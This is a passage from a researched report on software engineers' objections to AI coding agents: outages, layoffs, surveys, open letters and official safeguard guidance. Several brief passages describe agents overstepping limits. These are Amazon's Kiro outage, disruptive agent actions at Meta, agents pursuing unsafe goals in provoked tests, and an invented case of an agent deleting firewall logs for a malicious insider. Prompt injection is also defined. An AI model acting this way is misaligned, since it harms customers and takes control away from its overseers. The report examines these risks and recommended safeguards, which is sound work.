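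Losing engineers leaves more incident work for each one who remains. Orosz reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20 to 30 per cent of their engineers to AI training work, on top of the layoffs. If a team lost a quarter of its engineers and its total time on incidents stayed 70 per cent above the old level, each remaining engineer would spend about 2.3 times as much time on incidents as before.

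Orosz also argues that a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers. Each person is on call one week in six in a team of six, but one week in four in a pod of four, and more often when someone is ill or on holiday. He spoke to teams that had lost the engineers who knew their systems best. Managers who plan as if engineers were interchangeable will overlook this loss, because the people who leave may be the ones who could have fixed the next incident quickly.

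### Who warned, and what changed

Senior managers at both companies recognised some of the problems in writing. At Amazon, Treadwell admitted in a briefing note that safeguards for some uses of AI were incomplete. At Meta, Bosworth showed in a post that features had grown far more slowly than code. So managers pushing for more use of AI could see much of what worried their engineers. But both men wrote after their companies had set targets and given agents wide access, when it was harder to change course.

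Every documented change at Amazon followed an outage. The company required peer review for production access after the December outage and began the 90-day reset after the March outages. If the employees' account is correct, Amazon could have avoided the December outage by applying its usual approval rule to changes made through Kiro. The approval would have taken a colleague a few minutes. It would not have helped with the engineer who followed bad advice in March, unless the second reviewer knew that the wiki was out of date.

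Meta had more warning. The infrastructure teams spoke up in March and the post about disruptive agents appeared in April, so executives had at least a month to respond before the May layoff. They went ahead with it and moved thousands more people out of their existing teams. Both decisions left fewer people to maintain the systems whose reliability had raised concern. However, some harm had already occurred by then, including the March data exposure, so the warnings were about a problem that had already started.

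Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind and cancelled the November wave. He may have been responding to engineers' dissent, since staff were in open revolt by 19 May. But by then internal data also suggested that agents were not delivering the expected gains, and some investors were questioning what Meta had to show for its spending on AI. Bosworth's post came in June, too late to have prompted the decision, though executives may have seen earlier versions of its figures.

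Zuckerberg's later remarks give some support to the explanation that the technology disappointed him. At a staff meeting in July, he said agent development over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*. But he said this two months after the decision, and a chief executive would probably rather blame slow technology than admit a staff revolt had worked. If slow progress was the main reason, the plan could return when agents improve.

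Meta has kept other parts of Project OT. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June, and the company still plans to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and infrastructure this year. Zuckerberg has promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, but this does not rule out cuts to individual teams or larger cuts in 2027. In September, Orosz described teams that had lost 30 to 40 per cent of their people and were struggling with the workload. Zuckerberg told staff in July that he expected agents to bring benefits within three to six months, or between October 2026 and January 2027. The second wave of layoffs would have taken place in November, perhaps before those benefits had arrived.

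## What do engineers object to, and how well founded are the objections?

Most engineers who object to agents object to how their firm deploys them, including how much access an agent gets and who takes the blame for its mistakes. Their best-supported objections concern permissions and the amount of output people have to check. There is less evidence that agents do lasting damage to code or skills, and the claim that AI slows experienced developers down is probably out of date.

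### Six objections

One way to sort the objections is by who suffers if the engineer is right and the firm goes ahead anyway. An objection is about safety if customers suffer, and about working conditions if the engineer does.

| Objection | Who suffers if it is right | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has permissions it does not need | Customers, when it changes or deletes the wrong thing | Safety |
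| There is too much output to review | Customers, through missed faults, and overloaded reviewers | Both |
| Engineers answer for work they do not control | The engineer who takes the blame, and customers if her approval means little | Both |
| Code quality is declining | Customers, perhaps much later, and whoever maintains the code | Both |
| Engineers are losing their skill and craft | Engineers, and customers once nobody can check the agent | Both (skill); working conditions (craft) |
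| Agents will take engineers' jobs | Engineers | Working conditions |

The two kinds of objection need different remedies. A promise of no layoffs would calm fears about jobs, but it would not make an agent with too much access any less dangerous. The objections also overlap, because layoffs become a safety problem when the people who leave are the ones who know how to repair the systems, as happened in some of Meta's teams.

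### Five costs at a Danish company

The closest look at how these objections feel from the inside is *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026), a study of a Danish software company with 1,200 employees. The company, which the researchers call SoftHouse, makes systems for public health, government and taxation. It launched an AI programme in January 2025, and the researchers interviewed 21 of its staff about a year later. They identified five psychological costs:

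- **Uncertainty distress:** the tools change so fast that staff cannot tell which skills are worth learning.
- **Accountability anxiety:** staff have to answer for output they cannot fully vouch for.
- **Cognitive load intensification:** checking the output takes more mental effort than staff can comfortably sustain.
- **Craft identity disruption:** people who saw themselves as writers of code now instruct a tool that writes it.
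- **Meaning and satisfaction erosion:** the work is less rewarding.

Engineers worry about being held accountable for AI-written code, so they feel they have to read all of it, which adds to their mental load. One engineer said the work "would be a lot faster" if they were not responsible for what the AI produced.

SoftHouse encouraged its staff to use AI but did not require it. Even so, pressure to adopt AI made the drawbacks worse. Staff rated their own AI "maturity" on a scale from 1 to 5, and the company wanted them to reach the upper levels. A test manager who had seen news of AI-related firings said "everybody is also motivated to use AI by fear". Unclear rules also made things worse. SoftHouse had not finished its AI policy, and some people avoided AI altogether because they did not know what the policy allowed.

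All ten engineers in the study described four of the drawbacks, and seven described the heavier mental load. None of the five senior managers described a heavier load or a loss of craft or meaning, though three described uncertainty and two described anxiety about accountability. Architects, who design systems, were among the keenest users. One engineer thought this was because they could now build prototypes and "they don't have a developer saying no to them". Managers and architects who judge the tools by their own experience will probably underestimate the problems engineers describe.

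Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI itself. People who used it less did so mainly because of customers' restrictions, a lack of useful applications in their role and the demands of their normal work. Several used it heavily while trying to limit the damage. One engineer began each day coding by hand because "if you don't use it, you lose it".

The study cannot show how common these costs are elsewhere. The interviewers asked directly about concerns and counted even a single mention, so it is less striking that all ten participants raised them. The director of the AI programme recruited the volunteers and knew who they were, which may have discouraged outright opponents.

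But a larger survey also found engineers setting limits on AI without rejecting it. Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) surveyed 860 Microsoft developers for *AI Where It Matters*. The developers already used AI heavily for coding and testing and wanted it to improve, but wanted to keep it out of work such as mentoring. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and the survey excluded people who had never used any.

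### What developers want before they give agents more freedom

In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site. It excluded another 380 submissions, most because they were completed suspiciously fast. About two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, and half used agents every day. The sample leaves out people who refuse to use agents, so it will understate outright opposition.

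The researchers asked what would make respondents willing to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66 per cent asked for more reliable agents, and 59 per cent asked for at least one of three safeguards: set limits on what agents are permitted to do, a way to see what agents do and why, or a way to undo their mistakes. Official guidance recommends much the same safeguards. Many of these developers, then, who object on safety grounds also say what would lead them to withdraw the objection.

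Their own habits are less careful than their concerns suggest. Although 64 per cent were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions, the same share often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent did this, compared with 43 per cent of people who knew of none. This is a better reason for managers to narrow agents' permissions than to dismiss the concern, because an account without permission to delete a database cannot delete it even when the person approving requests is tired or busy.

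The survey also supports the complaint about review. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, which fits the fall in human review at the company that doubled its pull requests. Half the respondents said agents had reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, so an engineer can sincerely recommend agents and still complain about supervising them.

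Half also agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. People who agreed more strongly tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, but the correlation was weak (0.21, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Wu and colleagues did not test whether orders from managers add to this pressure, though they might well. A heavy workload could also cause both the pressure and the hasty approvals.

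### Who likes AI at work?

Employees in general have become more negative about AI. Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, counts a mention of AI as positive if it appears under a job's "pros" and negative if it appears under the "cons". Glassdoor's *Worklife Trends 2026* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American reviews mentioning AI in 2026 were negative and 43 per cent were positive, down from 55 per cent in 2025.

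Opinions vary widely by job. Company leaders were the most positive group, at 67 per cent, while 98 per cent of comments from insurance claims adjusters were negative, according to *Workers Are Turning Against AI At Work, Especially Women* (Allwork.Space, 2026). Software engineers leaned positive and IT workers negative, according to *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026). An engineer who objects to agents does not represent the views of the whole profession, and a manager can usually find another who disagrees.

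However, praise for AI does not necessarily mean support for agents. Of the detailed positive comments, 44 per cent praised the company for benefiting from the AI boom. An engineer who likes her employer's growth but thinks its agents have too much access would count as positive. Some critics also wanted more AI, with 9 per cent of detailed complaints saying the employer was moving too slowly. Reviewers choose to write, so they do not represent all employees.

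The most common detailed complaint was fear of replacement (20 per cent), followed by employers forcing staff to use AI (14 per cent). How a firm introduces AI also seems to matter. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,278 reviews from large American companies by the AIDE Institute, which tracks AI adoption. At companies where leaders' talk about AI outpaced its implementation, 27.5 per cent of reviews about AI were negative, compared with 7.2 per cent at companies that led with implementation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some of the resentment is a reaction to exaggerated claims.

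Merchant argues that people's feelings about AI depend on their power at work, because leaders decide when to use it and rarely suffer for its errors, while their staff must use it and answer for the results. This argument fits the gap between leaders and other employees, and the differences between managers and engineers at SoftHouse. Allwork.Space reports that the occupations most exposed to AI were somewhat more positive about it than some less exposed ones, which does not fit Merchant's further suggestion that workers like AI less the more they are exposed to it.

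### Does AI slow developers down?

For a time, a good experiment supported sceptical engineers. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them faster, as Fortune reports, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it.

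METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the original group and 4 per cent for the new one. Both estimates are uncertain, and the plausible range for the original group ran from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because more developers were declining to take part to avoid doing half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Both choices removed cases where AI was likely to help most, so the true gain is probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people from taking part.

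People on both sides have overstated their claims about METR's follow-up study. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18 per cent gain. The Next Web says that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to participate, but METR collected data on more than 800 tasks and says that the problem seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks.

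The 2025 trial tested early-2025 tools, which few experienced engineers still use, and METR thinks developers were probably getting more help from AI by early 2026. The result is therefore poor evidence that today's agents waste experienced engineers' time. But the trial also found that developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This makes engineers' impressions of their own speed weak evidence, whether or not they like the tools, and the same applies to executives' impressions of how fast others work.

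### Which predictions came true?

Each objection implies a prediction, and some of the predictions have failed. At the company that doubled its pull requests, output rose as each developer used more AI, which should not have happened if agents still slowed experienced developers down. The company's revert rate also stayed flat, which counts against predictions that AI-written code would be obviously bad. When METR asked developers to work without AI, it found that they had not tired of the tools.

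Engineers who expected agents to produce more code than people could review were right. Those who expected broad permissions to cause trouble in production were also right. Amazon had such an outage in December 2025, which shows that the danger is real, although a single case cannot show how often to expect it. Meta's figures also support the suspicion that much of the extra code would never become features that customers use.

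It is still unclear whether agents gradually damage code quality. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, but software tends to become more complex as it grows, with or without agents. A firm could check by comparing how long engineers take to make similarly difficult changes to old code written by agents and old code written by people.

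The evidence that using AI erodes engineers' skills is weaker still. "It's making me dumber for sure," one developer said in 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*. Such remarks show that people are worried, and the engineer at SoftHouse was worried enough to practise every morning, but neither measures a loss of ability. Reluctance to work without AI doesn't measure it either, since people can dislike doing something they are still able to do. Firms could test engineers every few months on finding faults without AI, which would be less disruptive than discovering a loss of skill during an outage.

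Fears of job losses have come true at some firms, including Meta and Block, but employment has not collapsed overall. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment among new American graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and says AI may be part of the reason. Junior engineers have more reason to worry than the overall employment figures suggest.

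### Does self-interest discredit a warning?

Managers sometimes suspect that engineers who warn about agents are protecting their jobs, and some probably are. A warning from such an engineer is still evidence of danger, unless the engineer would have given it just as readily when there was no danger.

Suppose a firm considers 100 deployments, of which ten are dangerous. A careful engineer warns about nine of the dangerous ones and nine of the 90 harmless ones, so half of her 18 warnings are right. If fear for her job makes her warn about the same nine dangerous ones but 45 of the harmless ones, only nine of her 54 warnings are right, or one in six. Her self-interest has made her warnings much less useful, but a deployment she warns about is still more likely to be dangerous than one picked at random.

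The same arithmetic applies to managers. A careful manager calls 81 of the 90 harmless deployments safe, along with one of the ten dangerous ones, so only about 1 per cent of the deployments this manager approves are dangerous. If a manager who has promised the board a launch approves the same 81 harmless deployments but eight of the dangerous ones, the figure rises to 9 per cent. Since 10 per cent of all the deployments are dangerous, the firm learns almost nothing from this second manager's approval.

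These numbers are invented, and a firm will rarely know the real ones. But it can ask whether an engineer has ever approved a deployment and whether a manager has ever delayed one. It can also consider what the person is asking for. Having people review every change creates work for engineers, so the firm should check whether the reviews catch problems. Limiting the agent's account to fewer permissions protects few jobs, and may even let the agent take on more work.

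An engineer's self-interest can make her warning more credible. If she will be on call when the agent fails, she wants the service to keep running, as customers do. She may be too cautious, because she loses sleep when the agent fails and gains little when it saves money, but she has good reason to look for faults. A manager whose budget receives the savings while other departments pay for the failures has less reason to look for them.

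Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. The senior managers at Amazon and Meta who admitted in writing to problems with AI had little to gain by exaggerating them. An engineer who likes agents and uses them every day, but still refuses to give them administrator rights, also has little to gain by exaggerating their problems.

Fear of losing a job is a legitimate reason to object to a plan, and an engineer should not have to present it as a safety concern to be heard. But that fear is not evidence about what the agent will do. Many safety claims can be checked without relying on anyone's honesty. In the invented shop, the engineer said the agent's account could switch off fraud checks. The security team can check this in a few minutes, regardless of how she feels about her job or what the technology chief has promised the board.

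## How do engineers express dissent, and what follows?

Engineers who object to an agent or a mandate can comment in a review, refuse to comply, sign a letter, leave or talk to a reporter. Many say nothing. In the documented cases, firms agreed mainly to narrow requests that required little of them. Open letters drew more attention, but there is no sign yet that the Amazon letter of 2025 or the Microsoft letter of 2026 changed how either company uses AI.

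### Exit, voice and silence

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain. A manager has more reason to listen to an engineer who could easily work elsewhere. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

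Staying and saying nothing is also common. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence is often a shared habit. Managers who dislike bad news make decisions centrally and ask for little feedback, and staff learn from one another that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. When Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, 85 per cent recalled an important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss.

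James Detert and Amy Edmondson found in 2011 that people also follow unspoken rules about speaking up, sometimes without having had a bad experience themselves. They assume that criticising a plan will offend the boss behind it, and that they need solid data or a solution before they speak. They avoid going over their boss's head or embarrassing them in front of others, and they expect speaking up to hurt their careers.

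The engineer in the invented shop would run into all of these rules. The technology chief has promised the board savings, so she would be criticising the chief's plan by objecting. She cannot have solid data on how often the agent will fail, because even a three-month trial would not reveal it. Her manager cannot withdraw the promise, and if she objected at a design review, she would be doing so in front of other people.

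A weak job market gives engineers more reason to stay silent. Munis (2026) reported in late April that technology companies had laid off about 92,000 people in a tough year. Suppose an engineer sees a 5 per cent chance that objecting will cost her the job. If finding another takes two months, the expected cost is about two days' pay, but if it takes eight months, the cost is about eight days' pay. Most of the benefit of a safer agent goes to customers, so even a small rise in her own risk might keep her quiet. But people who cannot leave have more reason to improve their workplace. A bad market may therefore lead engineers to dissent through petitions, which spread the risk, or anonymous letters, which hide who is taking it.

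### Power and personal risk

Software engineers are better paid and harder to replace than most employees, but *It's about power* (2023), by David Widder and colleagues, found that they often lacked the power to fix the ethical problems they saw at work. The paper draws on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. They generally had no trouble identifying problems, but their firms' incentives discouraged fixing them, and some participants could not afford to risk their jobs. The paper concludes that engineers need collective power more than help with spotting problems.

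*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Sanna Ali and colleagues, 2023) reports that even people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development struggled to do it. Their firms prioritised product launches and rewarded what they could measure, which rarely included ethics. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the specialists relied on. Without dependable procedures, each specialist had to persuade colleagues individually and risk annoying them. That risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

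An engineer who objects to an agent probably faces the same obstacles. A firm with a usage target gets a usage figure every week, but it has no way to count an outage that her objection prevented. A reorganisation like Meta's can also remove the one manager who understood her concern.

In a later study, *Power and Play* (2024), Widder and colleagues had three corporate teams and one activist team play a game designed to start discussions about AI ethics. Power within a team and ideas about which topics were in scope affected whether people felt able to criticise. The researchers thought such games were unlikely to change a product directly but might help critics find allies.

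### From a comment to a leak

The table lists forms of dissent roughly from mild to strong. Most of the cases concern agents or mandates, but the union and resignation cases concern AI more generally.

| Form | Case | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in review | Security staff raise concerns about agent projects | In Apono's survey, 21% of security professionals reported significant delays or reduced scope |
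| Complaint to management | Staff at the Chinese medical-device company object to 200 queries a month | Headquarters halved the target, but 15 branches still enforced the old one in December |
| Written objection | A post at Meta describes disruptive actions by agents | Meta went ahead with its May layoff and transfers |
| Refusal | Engineers at Coinbase do not adopt AI coding tools | Coinbase dismissed them |
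| Petition | More than 1,000 Meta employees oppose computer tracking | Meta paused the tracking after the layoff |
| Union bargaining | Game testers at Microsoft's ZeniMax studios negotiate over AI | They won notice of AI that may affect their work, and a right to bargain over it |
| Resignation | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI in 2024, saying safety had lost out to products | OpenAI formed a board safety committee, whose members included its chief executive |
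| Disclosure to the press | Amazon staff describe outages involving AI to the Financial Times | Amazon disputed much of the reporting |

Refusal works best when engineers control what they are refusing. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, more than half the respondents said they would never give an agent administrator rights, and they can usually enforce that decision on their own machines. Refusing to use AI at all is much riskier because it shows up in the usage logs.

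Engineers who resign over a mandate rarely announce it, so a firm can count them as ordinary turnover. Jan Leike was unusual because he had co-led a prominent safety team at OpenAI and publicly explained why he resigned. OpenAI announced a safety committee less than two weeks later, though other staff had also left and the company was facing wider criticism.

The public learned a great deal from the leaks about Amazon, but the leaks probably had less effect on Amazon's engineering. The March 2026 briefing note shows that managers were already discussing weak safeguards before the press saw the note.

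### The Microsoft letter of November 2026

A group calling itself "Concerned Microsoft Workers" began circulating an open letter inside Microsoft before 26 October 2026, when the company offered to pay about 60,000 employees to leave. The New York Times brought the letter to public attention in early November. Sakshi Post's *Microsoft Employees Revolt Against AI* (2026) quotes the letter's best-known line, that working at Microsoft "has become joyless and demoralizing".

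*Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026) reports that the signatories blame a "speed-at-all-costs" approach to AI. They write that managers press staff to use AI for nearly everything, often with little training and no reason except speed. Staff then learn one new tool after another, correct poor output and remove features that don't work well. The signatories also cite heavy workloads, repeated reorganisations and the threat of replacement.

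The signatories' complaints extend beyond the workplace. Kanchwala's *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'* lists their objections to secretive data-centre projects and to contracts with US immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. They also claim that Microsoft's own research shows agents do not put users' safety first, and that internal plans include discussion of getting people hooked on AI products.

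They oppose any use of AI that lacks protections for workers and communities or leads Microsoft to break its environmental promises. They want employees to help decide how Microsoft builds and uses AI. They also want the company to stop tying AI use to rewards or reprimands and to recommit to its 2030 environmental goals.

Some of the letter's claims have partial support. Vibes' *Speed at all costs* (2026) is an AI-written check of the letter, so it is only as reliable as the reporting it links to. It cites a 2025 memo telling Microsoft's developer division that AI use was "no longer optional" and should inform performance reviews. It also describes a memo, seen by the New York Times, showing that Microsoft reduced one employee's stock award partly for not consistently showing speed and a willingness to experiment, including with AI. This shows that some managers linked AI use to rewards,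 but it covers only one division and one employee. Vibes found no independent evidence about the quality of training.

The claim about agents' safety appears to rest on research, co-written by Microsoft staff, in which agents from several vendors pursued unsafe or infeasible goals in about 81 per cent of test tasks. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this behaviour, so the figure does not show how often agents do this in ordinary work. The claim about addictive products has stronger support. 404 Media published a planning document for Scout, Microsoft's AI assistant, that listed "Make people addicted" as phase one. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called that a non-goal.

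Sakshi Post does not report a reply from Microsoft or the number of signatories. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether dozens or thousands of people signed the letter. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because contractors, vendors, interns and staff at subsidiaries such as LinkedIn can all join the group. Nadella's later remarks show no sign that he backed down. *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026) reports that in early December he presented a team of 11 developers as a model for the company and complained that not every team had "got the memo" on AI.

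The exit offer may reduce dissent more than any reply would. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer to about a quarter*, explains that it is open to about 27 per cent of the workforce and that the payment equals Microsoft's standard severance. On Hirschman's account, some of the most dissatisfied people will take the money, leaving fewer critics behind. Microsoft expects a much lower acceptance rate than for its retirement programme in the spring, which would limit the effect.

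Organisers are trying to reach people before they decide. What We Will's *Microsoft Workers Solidarity Call* advertises an online meeting for 7 December, two days before the deadline, with one discussion group for "Fence-Sitters" and another called "Organizing Your Anger".

### Other letters, protests and unions

Amazon employees had published a similar letter a year earlier. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the staff group behind it, lists 1,235 employees and 4,034 outside supporters. The employees describe higher expected output, shorter timelines and "mandates to build AI tools for wasteful use cases". They want working groups of non-managers to have significant control over whether and how their departments use AI, and over any AI-related layoffs.

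The signatories range from warehouse packers to principal engineers and directors. They make up fewer than one in a thousand of Amazon's roughly 1.53 million staff (Fortune, 2025). The organisers collected signatures for about a month before publishing, according to HR Grapevine's *'Staggering damage'* (2025). They list signatories by job title instead of name, and have reason to be careful, because Amazon dismissed two of the group's organisers in 2020, saying they had broken company policies. Amazon settled with the two the next year, after US labour officials found merit in their complaint.

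The letter appeared a few weeks before Kiro's December outage but did not warn of it, since it did not mention agents' permissions. Amazon kept its weekly usage target after the letter.

*Microsoft hit with worker protest over its sale of AI* (Biesecker, 2025) covers another protest, held in February by Microsoft workers who objected to the company's services for the Israeli military. Microsoft later dismissed several protesters, including two who had interrupted its anniversary event, and said they had broken company rules. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit used them for mass surveillance. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited the newspaper's reporting. The protests may have added to the pressure, but several workers lost their jobs after protesting openly, whereas the Guardian's sources remained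 anonymous.

A union contract can oblige a firm to do what engineers could otherwise only request. The ZeniMax agreement, which the Communications Workers of America announced in December 2023, covers a few hundred game testers, and the right to bargain over a tool does not include the right to reject it. Romsey's *Microsoft and AFL-CIO Partner on Developing AI* (2024) reports that Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, announced a partnership that same month to involve union members in developing AI. The Microsoft letter suggests that many employees still feel they have no say. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes American technology workers forming and joining unions, but a new union can take years to win a contract.

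### Hidden dissent and "sabotage"

Staff can also resist without telling anyone, by ignoring a tool or using it just enough to meet a target. Managers may mistake this for agreement. At the Chinese medical-device company, an employee who submitted exactly 200 pointless queries looked like a success in the usage figures.

The best-known figure on hidden resistance comes from a survey by Writer, which sells AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. They questioned 2,400 employees and executives who used AI at work. Greenberg reports in *Not Adopting AI?* that 29 per cent of employees, and 44 per cent of those from Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy.

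Greenberg's examples of "sabotage" are entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools, and refusing to use AI. None of these requires an intention to do harm, although the word usually means causing damage on purpose. An engineer who secretly uses a better coding agent than the one her employer bought would count, and so would a colleague who refuses to use either. The engineer's behaviour may be a security risk, but it is a sign of enthusiasm for AI. The 29 per cent figure also doesn't measure how many people reject AI completely, because everyone in the sample used it.

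Writer also benefits from the alarm, because it sells the company-wide AI systems with "full IT supervision and control" that its executives recommend. The survey does suggest why people might hide their objections, since 60 per cent of the executives surveyed planned to lay off employees who could not or would not use AI.

Jamie MacLennan, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the workplace health company TELUS Health, made a similar claim in September 2026. He told an audience in Sydney that the company's research was finding "a significant number" of staff actively sabotaging AI strategies. Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026) gives no percentage or definition, so the claim adds little to Writer's figure. MacLennan's explanation is more useful. He blamed employers for telling staff, especially younger ones, that AI would take their jobs,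 and asked why staff who heard this would not behave destructively.

WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff use other software, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. In the past 30 days, 54 per cent of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work by hand, while another 33 per cent had not used AI at all. These figures do not support the Fortune headline on *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which claims that 80 per cent "outright refuse" adoption mandates. Someone who wrote one email without AI might count as bypassing it, and WalkMe itself says the non-users have received little training or support and are not resisting.

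Some apparent sabotage may be confusion about the rules. In WalkMe's survey, 34 per cent of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved, and only 21 per cent had ever received a warning about AI policy.

### Which objections changed a decision?

Dissent succeeded most clearly when a firm could change what engineers objected to without abandoning its plans. The Chinese company could halve its quota and keep its AI assistant, and Meta could pause its tracking and keep building agents. Managers would have to give up much more to meet demands for a share of control over AI, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft is known to have agreed to such demands. An engineer who wants an agent's account to have fewer permissions therefore has a better chance of success than one who wants a vote on AI strategy, although the vote might prevent more problems.

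Firms mostly retaliated against people they could identify, such as the engineers at Coinbase and the protesters at Microsoft. Anonymity gives critics some protection, but it also makes it harder for managers to ask them what they have seen and for outsiders to judge how much they know.

The public record probably makes dissent look less effective than it is. Engineers who get what they want inside their firms have no reason to tell a reporter, and firms have little reason to announce that an engineer talked them out of a mistake. Suppose 100 engineers object internally and 40 succeed. If six of the other 60 go public and one succeeds, newspaper readers will see one success in six, while the real rate is 41 in 100.

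The record also leaves out failures. It excludes people who never spoke up, left quietly, or signed agreements not to discuss why they left. A researcher with access to one firm's design reviews could do better by counting the objections to agents and checking which changed the design.

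## Do firms adopt the safeguards that practitioners recommend?

Many firms adopt some of the safeguards that officials and practitioners recommend, but few seem to adopt nearly all of them. One common reason is that managers don't want to pay for safeguards or delay a launch. Practitioners are sometimes an obstacle too. Security staff leave out safeguards they recommend themselves, and data scientists at one firm largely ignored a process that their colleagues had worked hard to support. Some recommendations are expensive or unproven, so a firm is not always wrong to reject one.

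### What officials recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. Their strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering simpler options first, such as abolishing a low-value process instead of automating it.

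The agencies list more than 100 practices for agents that firms decide to deploy. They recommend narrow permissions, human approval, logs, and passwords and keys that expire when a job is finished. They say an uncertain agent should stop and pass the problem to a person. They also advise firms to give an agent more freedom in stages and take some of it back after failures.

In one of the agencies' invented examples, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Either an account that could not edit logs or a rule that a person must approve any request to delete them would have prevented the deletion.

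Read literally, the low-risk rule excludes much of what firms already do. The checkout service in the invented shop handles payments, so even the careful version of that project would probably break the rule.

Singapore's framework leaves more room for such projects. IMDA launched it in January 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. That feedback probably made the advice more practical, though companies also have an interest in advice they can already follow. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance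 Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) explains that compliance is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### How many firms follow the advice?

*Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) reports the results of a 2026 survey by Deloitte, which sells consulting on AI. The survey covered 3,235 people in 24 countries. About 75 per cent of organisations planned to deploy agents within two years, and 21 per cent had a mature model for governing them.

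In a second survey, the research firm Ponemon Institute asked 1,878 IT and security practitioners about a more specific safeguard. It ran the survey for OpenText, which sells security software. *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* summarises the results in Security Management, the magazine of the security professionals' association ASIS. The table lists these surveys alongside figures from earlier sections.

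| Safeguard | Reported use | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI policy | 38% of organisations | Trend Micro's survey of 3,700 decision-makers |
| Mature governance model for agents | 21% of organisations | Deloitte's survey of 3,235 people |
| Tools or processes for responding to AI misuse | 65% of senior executives and 35% of staff say their organisation has them | Ponemon's survey of 1,878 practitioners |
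| Human review of code changes | 68% of changes, down from 89% | Records of the company that doubled its pull requests |
| Careful reading of agents' permission requests | 47.7% of users say they do it | Salerno and colleagues' survey (107 answers) |

The first three rows cover what an organisation has in place, and the last two cover what people do. An organisation can have a policy that requires human review even though a third of its code changes get none. None of the figures measures how many firms give their agents narrow permissions, the safeguard that most official advice puts first.

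The Deloitte figure is also hard to interpret because "mature" is a matter of opinion, and a firm that runs no agents has little need for a mature model for governing them. In the Ponemon survey, only 38 per cent of respondents said their organisation had fully or partly adopted agents. If the same were true of Deloitte's sample, only 55 per cent of adopters would have a mature model, even if every organisation with such a model had adopted agents.

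Some firms without safeguards are holding back from adopting agents. In Ponemon's survey, 43 per cent of respondents cited a lack of proper risk and security controls as a reason their organisation would not adopt them. This was the most common reason, ahead of complex integration (38 per cent) and high costs (32 per cent). A firm that waits until it has controls is following the official advice, even though it would appear in a survey as a firm without them.

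### Why executives and staff disagree

Executives were nearly twice as likely as staff to tell Ponemon that their organisation had tools or processes for responding to misuse such as data leaks and prompt injections. Prompt injections are malicious instructions that trick a model into ignoring its original ones.

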